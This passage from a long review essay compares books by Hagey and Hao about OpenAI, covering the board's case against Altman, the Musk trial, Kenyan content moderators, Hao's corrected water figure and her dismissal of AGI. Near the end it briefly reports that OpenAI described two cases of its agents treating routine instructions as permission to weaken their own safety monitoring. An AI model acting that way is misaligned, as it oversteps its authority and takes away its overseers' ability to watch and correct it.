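His evidence against Altman had a similar weakness. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he believed what she told him. One section concerned a claim that Altman had misrepresented a lawyer's opinion on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, needed a safety review, but Sutskever had not asked the lawyer. He had named several other people the directors might want to interview, but he did not speak to them and could not recall the board discussing it. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

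This makes the agreement between Hagey's and Hao's books somewhat weaker evidence, because two reporters can confirm the same story from the same few witnesses. But it does not undo the main charge. Toner had checked the safety approvals herself. In video testimony at the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, she described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his "resistance of board oversight". Murati testified that he had "undermined" her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Reuters reported that Sutskever told the court he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", which makes Murati's change of sides after the firing more striking.

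Sutskever also had reasons to go easy on OpenAI. He still owned a stake in it, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. His confirmation of the accusations therefore deserves more weight than his criticism of the directors who acted on them.

Altman rejected all of this on the stand. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said. He told the jury that OpenAI had created an "extremely large charity" through hard work, and that Musk had abandoned it.

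The jury didn't have to decide whom to believe, because it found that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) reported that jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Even if he wins the appeal, that court may well send the case back for further proceedings rather than decide whether Altman should keep his job.

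The trial did at least make public evidence that WilmerHale's review had left private. Musk's companies have also brought a competition case, which does not concern who governs OpenAI, in which they accuse it of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. That case will go before a jury in Texas in March 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026).

### Whether Hagey is too kind

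Hagey gives plenty of space to Altman's admirers. The investor Peter Thiel told her that people should treat Altman "as more of a messiah figure", a line that Kirkus Reviews quotes in its favourable review. But the criticism that she is too kind to Altman fits her treatment of the agreements with departing staff better than it fits the rest of the book. Her reporting on Loopt and the firing is damaging to him. Transformer's reviewer wanted her to be harsher, but still thought hers the better of the two books because it connects Altman's early career with his later conduct.

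Mowshowitz has a better objection to how Hagey frames the firing. Her newspaper account opens with a dinner at which Thiel warns Altman that effective altruists have taken over OpenAI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members worry about dangerous AI. A hurried reader could conclude that the directors acted out of ideology, although Hagey's own evidence points to ordinary complaints about honesty and management. OpenAI's lawyer took up the same theme in Sutskever's deposition, asking about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, and its links to Anthropic's founders.

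Another complaint is that Hagey never explains Altman's inner life. She shows that he has wanted to work on AI since he was young and how he treats people who stand in his way, but says much less about why he wants to be in charge. That gap matters in a biography, though less for judging the board, which had to decide whether it could rely on what he told it. Sutskever said in his deposition that he doubted anyone saintly would end up running AGI. He expected the person in charge to be very good at handling power, and said the choice would be "like choosing between different politicians".

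## Karen Hao's "Empire of AI": the charge that OpenAI behaves like an empire

Hagey writes almost entirely about founders, executives, directors and investors. Karen Hao covers many of the same people in *Empire of AI*, but she is at least as interested in people who had no say in what the labs did, such as the workers in Nairobi who labelled text for OpenAI. She argues that OpenAI treats them much as European empires treated their colonies.

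Hao first planned a book about colonialism and the whole AI industry. She told The Intercept that she centered it on OpenAI because the company's decisions had produced the kind of AI most people now know, which needs enormous amounts of data and computing power.

### Hao's sources and OpenAI's refusal to cooperate

According to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025), Hao conducted about 300 interviews with some 260 people. About 90 of them were current or former OpenAI staff, and 40 more had worked at Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind or Scale AI, which supplies labelled data. She also drew on company memos and internal messages, but Altman would not speak to her.

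Hao wrote the first major profile of OpenAI for MIT Technology Review in February 2020, when the company still presented itself as an open and idealistic nonprofit. Her article was scathing and anticipated its turn towards commerce. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that the company then refused to speak to her for three years. Its communications team later invited her to interview employees at its headquarters for the book, but withdrew the invitation. Hao says OpenAI had promised for months to cooperate.

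In April 2025 Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had taken part in only two of the upcoming books about it, Hagey's and one by the journalist Ashlee Vance. Without naming Hao, he added that no book would get everything right, "especially when some people are so intent on twisting things".

The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* found that this distance gave Hao's account "more bite". It probably also gave readers less of Altman's side. But help from OpenAI would not have prevented her worst mistake, which came from a Chilean water agency's figures.

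### What makes a company an empire

Hao used to describe the whole AI industry as an empire. In the book she calls each company an empire of its own, because the old empires justified themselves by comparison with one another. The British said they were better than the Dutch, and the French said they were better than the British.

Her first parallel is that AI companies, like empires, take resources. They train their models on writers' and artists' work, and on personal material such as old photographs on Flickr, without asking or paying. (The Intercept is a party to a lawsuit against OpenAI over this.) The companies also need land, power and water. Altman has said he wants 250 gigawatts of data centres by 2033, about 45 times New York City's average power use of roughly 5.5 gigawatts. The estimated cost is $10 trillion.

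Hao's next charge is that the companies rely on cheap labour, and this is where her evidence is strongest. She also accuses them of controlling knowledge by employing or funding most AI researchers and suppressing inconvenient findings. OpenAI's agreements forbidding departing staff to criticise it fit this charge well. The broader claim is harder to assess, since researchers can depend on a company's money without being censored.

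The last parallel is the civilising mission. Empires claimed to bring progress to everyone, and warned that a worse empire would win if they held back. OpenAI first defined itself against Google, and American companies now more often point to China. Of Hao's parallels, this one explains the most about unaccountable power, because a leader can answer almost any attempt by a director or regulator to slow the company down by saying that someone worse will get there first.

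Hao thinks some of this is sincere. She describes "quasi-religious" movements in Silicon Valley, some expecting AGI to solve humanity's problems and others expecting it to kill everyone. At two company retreats, Sutskever burned a wooden figure that represented a deceitful superintelligence. Hao told Scientific American, in *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, that she could not tell whether Altman shares these beliefs or just finds them useful.

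Hao thinks people follow Altman because he works out what they want and describes a future in which they get it, and because many of his employees expect him to make them rich. She says he is the best possible ally for anyone who shares his aims and the greatest threat to anyone who opposes him. This would help explain why so few people supported the directors who fired him.

Hao also disagrees with Olson about the cost of AI. Olson argues that the expense pushed the founders towards rich companies. Hao says that OpenAI's executives helped to create that expense when they decided that leading the field meant using ever more data and computers. On her account, Altman chose the dependence on rich companies that Olson treats as almost unavoidable. This explains OpenAI's case reasonably well, but it cannot explain why DeepMind sold itself to Google almost two years before OpenAI existed.

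### The East India Company

While writing the book, Hao reread *The Anarchy*, William Dalrymple's history of the East India Company. She told Hendrix that the company started as a trader, gained economic leverage in India through trade, and turned this into political leverage, until it could do as it liked and leave other people to bear the consequences. The British crown backed the company throughout and eventually took it over, which made India a colony of the state.

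Hao sees the same alliance forming between American AI companies and the US government, each using the other to expand. In May 2025 Altman was in the Gulf at the same time as President Trump, and OpenAI was offering to build what it called "democratic AI" for foreign governments.

The comparison is limited because the East India Company collected taxes and had its own army, whereas OpenAI sells services to governments that can turn it down. Hao is right that economic dependence can come well before political control, and that a data centre is hard to undo once a country has built it. But the British state could overrule the East India Company, and eventually did, though far too late to help most Indians. The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic shows that it can act against an AI lab, so the alliance is less secure for the companies than Hao suggests.

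### The Kenyan data workers

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) exposed the Kenyan case in *Time* more than two years before Hao's book came out. OpenAI wanted to turn its GPT models into consumer products and needed a filter to stop them from producing violent or abusive text. Such a filter learns from examples that people have labelled, so from November 2021 OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company with an office in Nairobi. Many described child sexual abuse, murder, torture or suicide in detail. Hao reports that OpenAI also had its own models write horrific passages to give the filter a wider range of examples.

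About three dozen people did this work, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Their account of the conditions differs from Sama's:

| | Workers' accounts and documents, from Perrigo | Sama's response |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; one worker said managers refused requests for individual sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

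Hendrix gives a much higher workload for Mophat Okinyi, who at one point had a quota of 15,000 pieces of sexual content a month. As a quality analyst, Okinyi checked other people's labels, which may explain some of the difference.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work, between six and nine times what the workers took home. Sama said the rate also had to cover its infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, roughly what the junior workers earned.

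In *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023), Okinyi said that the work had left him with insomnia, depression and panic attacks, and that his wife had left him because he had changed. His team leader, Richard Mathenge, thought the counsellor was unqualified. He also said that he and his colleagues were proud of the work, because ChatGPT now refuses to write the scenes they had to read.

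OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyans had helped build the filter and called the work a necessary step towards safer AI. It said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health. It had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure. OpenAI told Kantrowitz that it had since asked Sama about working conditions, which suggests it knew little about them during the work.

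Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early. It had begun collecting images for OpenAI in a separate pilot project, and a billing document classed some of them as child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and blamed a miscommunication. Sama's managers gave employees a different reason for ending the contracts, that Time had just exposed the company's work for Facebook. When the contracts ended, most of the workers moved to other projects without their monthly bonus of about $70, and some lost their jobs. One worker said they had told Sama that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families".

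Hao told Hendrix that only ideology can explain why OpenAI's researchers get million-dollar packages while someone like Okinyi gets $2 an hour. This goes too far, because local wages and the scarcity of AI researchers explain much of the gap. They don't explain why so little of the $12.50 reached the workers, or why the counselling was so poor. OpenAI could have fixed both in its contracts at little cost, since the three contracts were worth only about $200,000 in total.

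The workers had almost no way to make OpenAI do this. Jerz's *‘It’s destroyed me completely’* quotes a news report on a petition alleging that the 51 moderators on Sama's OpenAI account had inadequate warning and psychological support. Some of the workers have tried to set up a union for African content moderators.

Hao also met Winnie, a Kenyan woman who found work through Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. Winnie helped teach chatbots which answers were good, and the material was not always upsetting. But she never knew which company she was working for or when the next task would come. When tasks appeared after months of waiting, she would work for 22 hours straight to feed her children.

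### The water error

In 2019, during a long drought, Google applied to build a data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people on the edge of Santiago. A local group called MOSACAT read all 347 pages of the application and found that the site could use 169 litres of drinking water a second. Hao wrote that this was more than a thousand times what the whole population of Cerrillos used.

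Her calculation went wrong in its second step:

- A flow of 169 litres a second comes to about 5.33 billion litres a year.
- A government document gave residential use in Cerrillos in 2019 as about 5.1 million litres. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1,045.
- The document should have said cubic metres, which are 1,000 litres each. Residents actually used about 5.1 billion litres, and the correct ratio is 1.045.

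Andy Masley, who ran an effective altruism group in Washington, noticed the mistake six months after the book was published. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025), he pointed out that Hao's figure left each resident with about 0.2 litres of water a day, less than a person needs to drink. The corrected figure is about 159 litres.

Hao replied that the number had seemed strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator had asked the water agency whether it had confused the units, but got no answer. Other journalists and organisations in Chile then vouched for the figure, so she used it. That was more checking than Masley had assumed, but dividing the figure by the population would have quickly shown the error. WIRED (2025) reported that she acknowledged the error publicly that November and thanked Masley. By then she had repeated the claim in interviews, including one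 with Hendrix.

Masley also objected to the 169 litres because it is the most that Google's permit would allow. A Google site in The Dalles, Oregon, with the same limit used only about 20% of it in a year, so he estimated that the Cerrillos site would use about 22% as much water as the residents. His rounded figure of a million gallons a day actually gives about 27%, but that is still much less than the residents use. He added that the local water system serves some 650,000 people, so the data centre would have raised total demand by about 3%.

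Hao (2025) published her corrections on 17 December. She now writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She declined to reduce Google's figure, arguing that scientists have not agreed on what discount to apply and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the water limit for three existing data centres by 48%. Her argument is a reasonable defence of the word "could", but readers would learn more if the book gave even a rough estimate of normal use.

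She also corrected her statement that AI could "consume" between 1.1 and 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year worldwide by 2027. The researchers she cited were estimating withdrawals, which include water that power stations take in and return. They expected only about a tenth as much to evaporate. Masley praised Hao for making both changes, though he still disagrees with parts of the chapter.

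The original error badly weakens the most striking example in Hao's argument about natural resources. A data centre that uses a thousand times as much water as a town would be plunder, but one that adds 3% to a regional system's water use looks more like an ordinary industrial project that people can reasonably support or oppose. The example also never fitted a case against OpenAI well, because the project was Google's and dates from three years before ChatGPT. Hao's example from OpenAI is smaller. In one month while OpenAI was training GPT-4 in Iowa, Microsoft's data centres used about 11.5 million gallons, or 6% of the local district's water. Masley calculates that 14 acres of Iowa corn need about as much.

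The error doesn't affect Hao's reporting on Kenya, her account of OpenAI's leadership, or her complaint about consent. Residents of Cerrillos had to search a long technical document to learn what Google was asking for, and when they finally got the attention of its headquarters, Google sent representatives who spoke no Spanish.

Some of Hao's critics have since exaggerated too. The introduction to a July 2026 podcast by Bateman and Masley (2026) describes her as having overestimated "AI's water use by one thousand times". Her error was in the figure for one town's consumption, and her figure for Google was correct.

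### Whether the comparison with colonialism goes too far

Transformer's reviewer admired Hao's reporting but found some of her comparisons distasteful. She likens the AI boom to the cotton gin, which made American slavery more profitable and so helped it spread. He thought comparing badly paid office work to slavery risked trivialising slavery. He also complained that she treats new technology as making life worse for people without power, when over the long run it has greatly increased life expectancy and reduced child mortality.

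Hao anticipates part of this in the book, where she writes that AI companies are "not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality" but resemble empires in how they take resources and justify taking them. But violence was central to how empires worked, because it stopped people from refusing. Sama's workers could leave, though they had few good alternatives, and several were sorry when the work ended. "Empire" therefore describes well how the companies justify themselves, but not how they get people to cooperate, which is mostly by paying them.

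### Whether Hao dismisses AGI too easily

Hao calls AGI an "unmoored" idea because scientists have never agreed on what intelligence is. Transformer's reviewer responds that most definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, depend instead on what a system can do.

Hao makes a better point about how OpenAI uses the term "AGI." She says Altman describes it to consumers as a wonderful assistant and to Congress as a cure for cancer, while the company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly tied it to earning $100 billion. It is hard to hold a leader to a company goal that he can redefine for each audience. These examples are evidence about Altman, but they don't show what machines can do.

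Events have since gone against her on that question. In 2025 she cited a survey in which about 75% of AI researchers doubted that the field was on the path to AGI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that even the experts had expected too little of AI. That month Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a proof, originally produced by an Anthropic model, that refuted two standard assumptions in theoretical computer science. In June 2025 Hao described AI's economic impact as "middling", but by Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026.

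AI still cannot do everything a skilled employee can. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI reported that none of six recent models met its standard for staff on any task taken from its own work. So AGI in OpenAI's sense may not have arrived, but calling it a matter of faith is no longer reasonable.

Hao also told Scientific American that she did not believe AI would develop "some kind of agency of its own". Whether or not this is agency, AI agents now do things nobody asked them to. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring.

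Hao's argument about power still applies to the companies. If AI can do most valuable work, the few people who control it will have far more power than they would if AGI were a myth. Hao weakens her case by dismissing this possibility, and she offers little to a board or regulator that must decide what to do if a lab builds AGI.

### Pressure from below

Hao used to recommend federal regulation, but by May 2025 she had given up on it because she thought the US government now shared the AI companies' ambitions. She proposes instead that people apply pressure wherever these companies need their data, labour, land, energy or water. Writers and artists can sue over their work, for instance, and towns can refuse data centres or demand something in return. She later helped create the AI Resist List, which Mahale describes in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI’s inevitability fuels resource*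 as a collection of grassroots campaigns from around the world.

These campaigns have had results. Hao said on Democracy Now! in June 2025 that residents of Cerrillos had blocked Google's project for four or five years, and that Chile's government now brings residents and companies together to discuss such plans. In Uruguay, the environment ministry refused to tell the researcher Daniel Pena how much water another Google data centre would need, because it considered the numbers proprietary. Pena sued, relying on a clause about water in the constitution, and won in March 2023. The figure was two million gallons a day, and thousands of people protested. By the end of the year Google had switched to a cooling system that uses no water and said it would cut the site to a third of its planned size. In January 2026 Hao said protests had blocked data centre projects worth more than $60 billion.

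So a court and a group of residents can overrule one of the world's largest companies on a particular building, but they cannot remove its chief executive or decide what its models do, and the company can look for another site. Hao's method would threaten a lab's leaders only if many communities refused such buildings at the same time, and those that want the tax revenue have a reason to accept them.

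She also wants people to build different kinds of AI. She compares large general models to rockets and small specialised ones to bicycles. Her favourite example of a bicycle is AlphaFold, which DeepMind trained on relatively few chips. But Google was paying for DeepMind's work, so Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, is a better example. In an interview for the AI Now Institute, Hao described how the station built a speech recognition tool to transcribe its archive, consulting its community throughout and promising never to give the recordings to a large technology company. The station kept control of its data and tool, which gave it much more control than the workers in Nairobi had, but it gained no say over what OpenAI builds.
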